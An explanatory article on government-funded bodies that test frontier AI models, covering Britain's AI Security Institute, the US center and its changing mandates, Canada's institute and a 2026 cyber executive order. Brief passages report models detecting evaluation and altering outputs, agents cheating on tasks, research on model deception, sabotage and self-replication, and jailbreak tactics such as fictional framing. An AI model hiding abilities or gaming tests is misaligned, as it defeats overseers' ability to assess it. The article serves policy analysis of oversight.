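# Government-funded research bodies that test frontier AI models

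## What a public AI testing body is and why governments want one

A public AI testing body is a technical team that a government pays to find out what the most capable AI models can do. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. The testers mostly want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer networks, and whether the safeguards against such misuse work. They often test a model before its public release. Britain set up the first such team in 2023, and the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries followed. Nearly all the models come from private companies, which mostly give the testers access voluntarily.

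### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at a given time. Definitions differ on where the frontier ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no such cut-off, and also includes models that lead in a single specialised field and the agents and robots that run on them. Both define the frontier by ability rather than by the amount of computing used in training because, as Brundage and colleagues argue, ability has more to do with the danger. As better models appear, an unchanged model can drop out of the frontier, and testers have to start again with its successor.

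An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The simplest kind looks like a school exam. A tester might ask which two common cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and what someone who has breathed it in should do. A marking scheme lists the points a good answer must contain. The tester mixes the question in with a few hundred others and asks it several times, because a model's answers vary. Tests for dangerous abilities can use the same format with much harder questions, such as why a certain laboratory procedure keeps failing and how to fix it.

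Many models now also work as *agents*, which plan and carry out multi-step jobs using tools such as a web browser, with little human help. To test an agent, the tester sets a task instead of a question. For example, the tester might give the model a browser, a calendar and a dummy bank card, and tell it to book the cheapest train that reaches Leeds before ten on Tuesday. The tester then checks the booking itself, not the model's account of it. In a cyberattack test, the task might be to break into a practice computer and read a file hidden there.

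A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. A model may be capable of giving help that its safeguards block, so a tester may need to examine both the capability and the safeguards. *Red-teaming* is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. If the model refuses a request, a red-teamer might rewrite it as a scene in a novel or split it into many harmless-looking parts. Brundage and colleagues compare this to penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own network. Such testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combinations of small ones that a checklist would miss.

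*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases a model, while there is still time to fix what the testers find. The timing matters most for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and whoever holds it can try to strip out the safeguards. Testers can also download the model without permission. The American testing center assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. The assessment appears on the center's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

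### What such a body can and cannot do

Most public testing bodies cannot demand documents, fine a company or keep a product off the market, as a regulator can. techUK (2024), the trade association of British technology companies, told its members that this was true of Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute intends its evaluations as early warnings, not as a stamp of "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer decides whether to release a system. UK AISI also cannot insist on seeing a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it relies on the goodwill of the companies and that only new legislation would change this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes the whole first wave of these institutes as unable to punish a company or compel it to pause a release.

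A standards agency develops methods of measurement and writes them down for everybody to use. It does not usually test each new product, and many of its standards are voluntary. The distinction between a standards agency and a testing body is less clear in the United States, where the US center is part of a standards agency. The center's duties include helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading evaluations of their systems for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

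Research funders choose which questions get money and can support work that no company would pay for, but a grant does not give anyone access to an unreleased model. Canada combines funding and testing in one institute. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, the institute funds outside researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and also runs projects that the government directs, including joint tests with other countries.

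A developer's own safety team has by far the best access to a model, because it can study the model during training, read internal records and question the engineers who built it. It may also be able to get the model changed or its release delayed, which no outsider can do directly. But the team works for the company that wants to sell the model, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on such teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

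Private evaluators do the work most similar to that of the public bodies. METR, an American non-profit, is one of the best known. It reviewed a report in which Anthropic, the maker of Claude, assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits in the field. A private evaluator can hire whom it likes and pay what it can afford, and it takes no orders from a minister. But it has no legal powers either, and its position is often weaker than a government's. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only the access an ordinary user has. The few who get more usually work under confidential contracts, and some depend on the company for both funding and access.

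### The case for public testers

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, made the case for public testing in an October 2023 speech (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that even they did not always fully understand what their models could become capable of. He argued that nobody should rely on them "marking their own homework", because they were also competing to build the best models fastest. He added that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security.

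Governments want these bodies because they know less about frontier models than the developers do. A developer has watched its model through training and internal use, while an official who has to write a law about it may have little more than the company's announcement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments must build their own technical expertise and that what they learned would feed into regulation. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), drew a parallel with cotton mills in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, which began with four men for thousands of mills. This is a good argument for expertise in the state, but the parallel is incomplete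 because the inspectors had a right to enter mills, whereas UK AISI has no right to access unreleased models.

The argument against relying on companies to check their own work is probably the easiest to accept. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what can happen when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. They also report that British and American government testers found safety problems in unreleased models and that the developers then fixed them. This is some evidence that outside testing is useful, although the companies might have caught the same problems themselves. An outsider who tests models from several rival companies can also compare them and apply lessons from one to the next, which no company's own team is in a position to do.

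A private evaluator such as METR could test models so that companies don't grade themselves, but some tests require secrets that governments hold. To judge whether an answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester has to know which steps are hard and which are already in textbooks, and some of that knowledge is classified. Testers also need to know what hostile states can already do in cyber attack, and some of that is classified too. Governments can also pass findings to each other through channels that private evaluators don't have. When Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security, they agreed to send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence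 Security*, 2026).

Even so, the argument may show only that someone in government has to take part in the testing, not that the testing body itself must hold the secrets. The evaluations the US center leads are unclassified, and NIST has it coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

### The case against

Governments compete with AI companies for the people who can do this work, and they pay less. Brundage and colleagues think most governments will struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up as the models change. They would have private auditors do most of the work, while governments set the rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones, roughly as in financial auditing. They also don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI. Several of them work for private evaluators, including METR. They discuss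 the failures of financial auditing at some length. The auditors of Enron and Wirecard missed enormous frauds, and auditors who depend on a few large clients have a reason not to look too closely.

Britain is a counterexample on hiring. Its AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top talent into government despite lower salaries. A smaller or poorer state may not be able to do the same.

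Skilled staff can do little without enough access. Most outside evaluators can only send a model prompts and read its responses. Some government institutes have had more access, such as to the model's written reasoning or internal documents. But an evaluation still usually covers a system at one point in time, and the company may update it afterwards without inviting evaluators back. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, were not yet feasible for any public or private auditor.

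This is why people worry about false assurance. Even if a testing body says that it does not certify models as safe, a company can announce that a government has tested its model, and many people will assume the model passed. Financial auditors have long faced the same misunderstanding, because the public believes that a clean audit means no fraud, which auditors never promised. AI testers also face a difficulty that auditors do not. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites research in which frontier models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated, and notes that they adjust their outputs when they do. If a model can hide an ability from its testers, even a law requiring tests would not be enough. Agents can also cheat on their tasks, and the US center has published research on this problem. These objections apply equally to METR or a company's own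 team, but a wrong all-clear from a government probably does more harm because people give it more weight.

A public testing body may also lack independence from industry and from its own government. It needs the companies' cooperation to examine their models, and *Signals in the Noise* warns that this closeness can lead to capture, where an overseer comes to serve the industry it watches, and can weaken support for tougher enforcement. The body also answers to politicians. The duties that NIST lists for the US center include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. Other countries may therefore not see such a body as neutral, even if it is independent of the company whose model it tests.

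### The main bodies in December 2026

Names in this field change often, and two bodies have used the acronym CAISI. One is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The other is the US center, which the US Department of Commerce called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025 to autumn 2026. In documents from that period, "CAISI" could refer to either one.

The UK government moved UK AISI out of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in July 2026, as it was dividing that department's functions among other departments (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Canada launched its institute in November 2024 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). All three bodies in the table belong to an international network, whose other members are Australia, the European Union, France,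 Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea (AI Security Institute, 2026).

| Country | Current name | Founded | Parent ministry or agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | 2023 | Cabinet Office |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 (announced) | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |

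## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and the institute it became

UK AISI began as a plan to help Britain build and use AI. Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million in April. Foundation models are general-purpose models trained on huge amounts of data. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money was for the infrastructure behind such models and for AI in public services, where the first pilots would start within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to put safety and reliability first, but mainly so that businesses and the public would trust AI enough to adopt it. The announcement contained no plan to test companies' unreleased models.

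Ministers modelled the Frontier AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. The government had let that group decide and invest faster than a ministry normally could, as Tech Monitor explained, and wanted the same speed for AI.

Ian Hogarth became chair in June. He had founded Songkick, a concert-listings start-up, and Plural, a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He reported directly to both Sunak and the technology secretary. By then the government's priorities had changed. Its *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* lists safety research as a key task for the coming months, because Britain was about to host the first global summit on AI safety. On 7 September ministers renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling Parliament that the new name acknowledged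 its role in evaluating risk at the frontier, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

### Building the team

The Taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a ministry of about 1,500 civil servants. When Hogarth arrived, the department's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to join. The Taskforce's first progress report, published on the day of the renaming, quoted what Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said about AI that May: "there's no one in the government who could get it right" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth replied that this could not remain true.

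Hogarth let people join without giving up their careers elsewhere. Yarin Gal became research director and kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, helped plan the research before the summit and returned to academic work a few months later. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, came on secondment. Other recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and American safety research groups. Hogarth also advertised jobs in the progress reports, with links to an application form.

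Recruiting leading researchers was still the hardest part. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted that it could not match company pay and that researchers also wanted the prestige of a leading lab and the chance to learn there. Hogarth offered them a public mission and a place on the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier models. He also tried to give them the working conditions of a company lab. Several AI companies had promised early access to their models. The Taskforce got computing power through the data science team at 10 Downing Street and helped to launch Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, for larger experiments.

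Well-known recruits probably made it easier to recruit others. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, recalled a candidate who, in July 2023, thought the Taskforce might hire some good people but doubted it would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind, joined as a research director in February 2024.

The Taskforce also needed people who understood government. Ollie Ilott, its first director, came from Sunak's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth, who joked that he was still learning to speak "civil service", thanked Sunak for giving up a key member of his staff. Hogarth probably could not have recruited Ilott if he had reported only to a junior minister.

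The advisory board included AI researchers and security officials. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led an OpenAI team working on making language models do what people intend. The security members were Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor and senior figure in British medicine, joined to represent people who would use AI at work. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, was also one of Sunak's representatives for the summit.

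The Taskforce, which Hogarth called "a start-up inside government", was still bound by civil service rules. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior official, remained responsible for its money, and the Treasury controlled its spending as it did the rest of the ministry's. Ministers answered for it in Parliament. Everyone it appointed had to follow the normal policy on conflicts of interest and the standard restrictions on jobs taken after leaving government. Hogarth and his team could make decisions quickly because they had delegated authority, and the prime minister wanted results before November. These two factors seem to explain the Taskforce's speed more than any exemption from the rules.

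### Buying in expertise

Recruitment takes months, and in September the summit was eight weeks away, so Hogarth used partnerships and contracts to cover subjects where the Taskforce was still short of staff. Trail of Bits, a security firm, worked on cyberattacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who led that work, had earlier run the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Another partner, ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. The Collective Intelligence Project worked on tests of social effects.

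The Taskforce signed three more contracts that autumn, with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks*, their subjects included how far AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and where existing safeguards were weak. The first of these is known as *uplift*, or how much better people do a task with a model than without it. By the end of October the Taskforce had also signed Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users and developers, and OpenMined, which builds software for sharing access to data and models.

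The Taskforce could hardly have had research ready for the summit any other way, but it was drawing on a very small field. ARC Evals had worked with two of the companies whose models the government wanted to examine, and Christiano, a co-founder of ARC, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. These links make Hogarth's description of the Taskforce as a "neutral third party" a little generous, though they don't show that anyone's judgement was affected.

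### Bletchley Park and the new institute

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, the Taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The government had just published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that AI "poses significant risks". Nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The countries at the summit also commissioned an international report on the science of AI safety, with Bengio as chair and British government staff as its secretariat.

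Hogarth wrote afterwards that this display of evidence led to the companies' agreement and the decision to make the Taskforce permanent. The dates fit his claim about the agreement better than his claim about the Taskforce, because Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, six days before anyone at Bletchley saw a demonstration. The summit probably mattered more as a deadline, because it gave Sunak a reason to back the Taskforce and gave companies a public occasion to cooperate.

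The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". The research team became the core of the institute and continued its evaluations and safety research there. Hogarth stayed as chair and the advisory board remained, while the government prepared to recruit a chief executive. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities would stay with the ministry as ordinary policy work. Sunak had announced the £100 million in April mainly for those two purposes, so the institute inherited the safety work that had grown since then but not most of the original plan.

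The new institute had separate tasks but remained part of the same ministry. The UK government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Parliament did not pass a law to create the institute, so a later government could rename, move or close it without a parliamentary vote. Later governments have since renamed and moved it.

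### The four progress reports

Hogarth published two reports as chair of the Taskforce and two as chair of the institute. He used an unusual measure of progress, his researchers' combined years of work on frontier AI. He did not give a headcount until February 2024.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023, when Hogarth arrived | 1 | 3 years | none announced |
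| September 2023, first report | not given | over 50 years | 6 |
| October 2023, second report | not given | 150 years | 11 |
| February 2024, third report | 23 | 168 years | over 20 |
| May 2024, fourth report | over 30 | not given | not given |

The February figures average about seven years of experience per researcher. If the average was similar earlier, the team had very roughly seven people in September and 20 in October. Counting years of experience could make a small team with a few senior recruits look large. It also doesn't show how much time each person worked for the team, since Gal had kept his Oxford job.

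Growth slowed after the summit. The total rose by about 100 years in the seven weeks between the first two reports, then by only 18 between November and January. Hogarth described this as a time to strengthen the team and settle its research plans. Some early recruits were also leaving. Krueger returned to academia, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in social harms whom Hogarth had announced in October, stepped back, partly to focus on other projects. In September Hogarth had planned to make the team another ten times larger, but by February his target was 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, more than double the number he had.

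The team's work is better evidence of its success. By February 2024 it had started testing companies' models before their release, less than eight months after Hogarth arrived to find one researcher. In the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report*, from May, Hogarth announced the first published results of its tests, on models that were already public. He also reported that the institute's own agents ranked in the top three on GAIA, a well-known test of general AI assistants. The ranking matters because a team that cannot build a good agent will underestimate what a model can do. The same month, the institute released Inspect, its evaluation software, free for anyone to use, and announced an office in San Francisco, where it could recruit people who did not want to move to London. By then Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI the previous October, was chief technology officer.

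### Objections at the time

Hogarth was an investor in the industry he now had to examine. On the day it appointed him, the government said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and that officials would keep checking for new conflicts as the work changed. The sales dealt with the most obvious problem, though the government gave them only as an example of what he had agreed to, and did not say how it would handle the investments of Plural, his fund. But his connections in AI probably helped him build the team faster. Hogarth wrote that researchers had been urging their friends to join, and that people had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce's work.

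Other critics thought the Taskforce worried too much about extreme risks, such as engineered pandemics or humanity losing control of AI, and too little about existing harms. Ministers answered that the institute would look at everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Its founding paper listed discrimination, manipulation and effects on democracy as subjects for evaluation, and described some of the more extreme risks as "contentious and polarising". The hiring partly supports the ministers' answer. Chowdhury worked on social harms, and after she left, Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead work on societal impacts. But the institute's tests in April 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, and did not include societal impacts, which had been one of its four testing areas in February.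 The critics seem to have been right that the institute put extreme risks first, although it did not ignore everyday harms.

People also objected that the arrangement had no basis in law. Sunak responded in his October 2023 speech, published by the UK government, by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the state to learn how to test models first. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, gave a House of Lords committee a similar explanation. She also argued for giving the work to government because private testers might get into legal trouble for handling the sensitive knowledge that some national security tests require.

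Sunak's case for building expertise before making rules was reasonable in 2023, when the ministry had only just hired its first few researchers. But a technology spreads while officials study it and becomes harder to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presented the new testing bodies as a way around this problem because they could gather information quickly. That only works if someone then uses the information to make rules. Three years later, the institute has far more expertise but still no legal right to see a model.

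### A new name and a new home

The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its acronym. The change from "safety" to "security" started an argument about its research priorities.

The institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, abolished the science ministry. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports, from a letter by three ministers, that the institute belongs specifically to a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That office also houses 10 Downing Street, so the institute is now in the prime minister's own office, whereas Hogarth had needed a special reporting line to reach the prime minister.

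Burnham's reorganisation also revived the word "taskforce", but the AI Taskforce of 2026 is a different body from the one Hogarth ran. Its job is to drive the government's overall AI strategy, including growth and better public services. Lord Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, chairs it. Ilott leads it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The plans Sunak announced in April 2023 and the testing that grew out of them are therefore together again at the centre of government, with one of the same officials involved.

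This could help the institute's findings reach decision-makers more directly, but it could also put the institute under pressure. The Cabinet Office now leads on getting the civil service to use AI, and a department with adoption targets may not welcome bad news about the models it is adopting. The institute had a similar problem in the science ministry, which also promoted AI. Responsibility for cyber security went to the department for digital, culture, media and sport, so the people who test whether models can break into networks no longer work in the same ministry as those who make cyber policy. In September some former science ministry staff were still waiting to hear where they would work. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished ministry.

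Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that month. Leung is vice-chair. She had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and gave up these full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises the new AI Taskforce on security. That she held both jobs at once for a time shows how closely the institute and Downing Street were connected even before the move.

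### What other countries copied

The governments of the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan welcomed the British institute when it opened, and all four countries now have testing bodies. The German government said only that it was "interestedly taking notice", and Germany has no seat of its own in the international network of these bodies. Britain's first partners were the American institute and the government of Singapore. By May 2024 Britain had signed an agreement with the Americans to make their testing compatible, and had begun a partnership with Canada that would let staff move between the two countries' institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that British officials often helped other countries set up similar bodies.

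Other countries most readily copied the basic idea of a technical team inside government that tests models but does not regulate them. Several also borrowed the name "AI Safety Institute". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several national institutes and independent evaluators now use the testing software Inspect. A new body that adopts it can start work without first writing its own, which saves a lot of effort for a country with only a handful of engineers.

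Few countries could copy the way Britain built its team. Hogarth had £100 million before he had a research plan, a prime minister who followed the work personally, and a summit that required everyone to work quickly. He could recruit from Oxford, Cambridge and London-based Google DeepMind, and the head of a major intelligence agency sat on his advisory board. A British prime minister can also create such a body in months without new legislation. Other governments mostly attached the work to existing institutions. The United States used NIST, and Canada used CIFAR for its outside research. Both arrangements provided existing staff and procedures, but neither gave the people running the testing the direct access to the head of government that Hogarth had.

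## The American center and its changes of name and mandate

The United States announced its testing body on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, directing NIST to write guidelines for testing and red-teaming AI models. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress and can be cancelled by the next president. Biden's order did not mention an institute. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside NIST to do the work he had assigned, which is probably why the institute lasted longer than the order.

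The Commerce Department initially wanted the institute to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and places where researchers could test for new risks. In its strategic plan of May 2024, the institute promised to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support other organisations in the field. It was concerned with individual rights and public safety as well as national security.

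Biden's order also required developers of the very largest models to report the results of their own safety tests to the Commerce Department. But this requirement gave US AISI no right to test models itself, and the institute relied on voluntary agreements with companies for access.

NIST's staff know a lot about measurement but much less about nuclear weapons or attacks on power grids, so in November 2024 US AISI formed the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) with agencies that had this knowledge. US AISI chaired the taskforce, and the other members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, ten national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency. They agreed to lend experts and facilities, develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises.

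A month earlier, Biden had divided the testing work in a national security memorandum. US AISI, the civilian institute that chaired the taskforce, became the government's main contact for companies on voluntary tests. The NSA was to develop fast, classified tests of how well models could attack computer systems, in coordination with the institute.

### CAISI and the turn to security

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, which ended the compulsory reporting. US AISI and its voluntary agreements remained in place, although its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June NIST (2025) announced that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, would "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would stay inside NIST. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship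 and regulation.

The word "safety" disappeared from the mission as well as the name. Lutnick gave CAISI six duties, two of which concerned foreign AI. One was to assess how capable American and rival systems were, how widely people were adopting foreign ones, and who was ahead in the international competition. The other was to look for security holes, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the systems of America's adversaries.

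| | US AISI, 2023–25 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Advance the science and practice of AI safety | Help industry test, secure and make use of commercial AI |
| Risks | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Help develop standards for authenticating it | Not among the duties |
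| Foreign models | Not a stated duty | Assess their abilities, adoption, security and foreign influence |
| Role abroad | First chair of the international network | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation, secure American dominance of standards |

The phrase "demonstrable risks" probably matters most for testing. A tester can show that a model helps someone break into a network. It is harder to demonstrate in advance that future models might escape human control, so a strict reading would exclude that danger. CAISI can still study it, because cyberattack and the two kinds of weapon are only examples.

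CAISI's duties changed less than Lutnick's announcement suggested. It was still industry's main contact in government for testing, as US AISI had been under Biden's memorandum, and it could still make voluntary agreements with developers. Its duty to coordinate with other agencies covered most of the departments that had joined TRAINS.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more duties. It was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, working with the models' developers and with agencies that had expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It was also to keep those tests up to date and help government bodies evaluate AI themselves. Finally, it was to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate".

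The center's work over the following year was more technical than the political language might suggest. NIST's publication list includes a paper on the statistics of evaluations and a review of how people monitor AI systems after release. CAISI also agreed to support evaluations for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

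In May 2026 Trump called off an order on AI safety because he feared it would hold back growth. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a request for up to 30 days of access to advanced models before publication. The request in an earlier draft was for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The full text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber security and has no provisions on biological or chemical weapons.

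The process begins with a classified benchmark, a set of tests of what models can do in cyberspace. Trump told three cabinet members to build it: the treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a *covered frontier model*. They had 60 days, until 1 August, and had to consult several White House officials and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

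The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is covered. He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the War Department. NIST is not in this second group. In a June letter to two of the officials the director must consult, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, interpreted the same passage as also letting the director decide when to share results with developers and researchers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The wording allows that interpretation.

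The cabinet members also had to design a voluntary framework for companies. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners also get the model early, so public release may come more than 30 days after the government first gets access. The aim is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar tool. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cyber security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

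Under Trump's order, nobody may use the framework section to create a compulsory licence, permit or advance clearance for developing or releasing a model. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, and agencies have to carry it out with the money Congress has already given them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that under the voluntary framework, the government could miss risks if a major developer refuses to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. But companies may not feel completely free to refuse. The same report notes that the administration, separately from this framework, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, which gives companies a reason to cooperate.

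### More weight for the NSA

The NSA had belonged to a taskforce that US AISI chaired. Under Trump's order, the NSA's director makes the central decision, and NIST's director is one of several officials the cabinet members consult as they design the system. Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, on the use of AI in national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, he told the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA to work with industry to protect data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. He required them to consult his science and technology adviser, but gave NIST no comparable role.

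CAISI lost the lead on deciding which models are dangerous in cyberspace, the area that Trump's order treats as most urgent, but it kept its work on biological and chemical weapons. The loss is easy to exaggerate, since Biden had already asked the NSA for classified cyber tests and CAISI's own duties covered only unclassified evaluations.

There is a good case for involving the NSA. It knows how states attack networks, which a standards agency mostly does not, and a public benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government considers dangerous. Budd called the NSA's expertise critical, although he wanted it to work together with CAISI. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the tests. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will pass the threshold, and that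 the public will not get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. A foreign company's government may also object if the company gives a model to an American intelligence agency.

Mingyan Liu makes a more basic criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, the office that designed it would have to notice the error itself, and no outside expert can catch it.

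Liu's description is slightly too strong, because the treasury and homeland security secretaries share responsibility for the benchmark. But neither department has the NSA's experience of breaking into networks, so the NSA will probably have the most influence over the tests. Even if all three contribute equally, the NSA's director makes the final decision.

Liu proposes adding an outside assessor for the standards. The Pentagon would choose it from federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centers can already handle classified material, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks existing contracts would keep both manageable.

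This would help more with technical mistakes than with independence from the government. The Pentagon funds most of the centers Liu names, and the NSA itself sponsors one of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would give the standards agency a public role again. That seems like an easy improvement, because the government could explain what makes a hospital or power company eligible without revealing anything about the secret tests.

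### The reported halt to public reports

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that his administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading AI models. The Journal cited several people familiar with the matter, as Hsiao (2026) noted the next day in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

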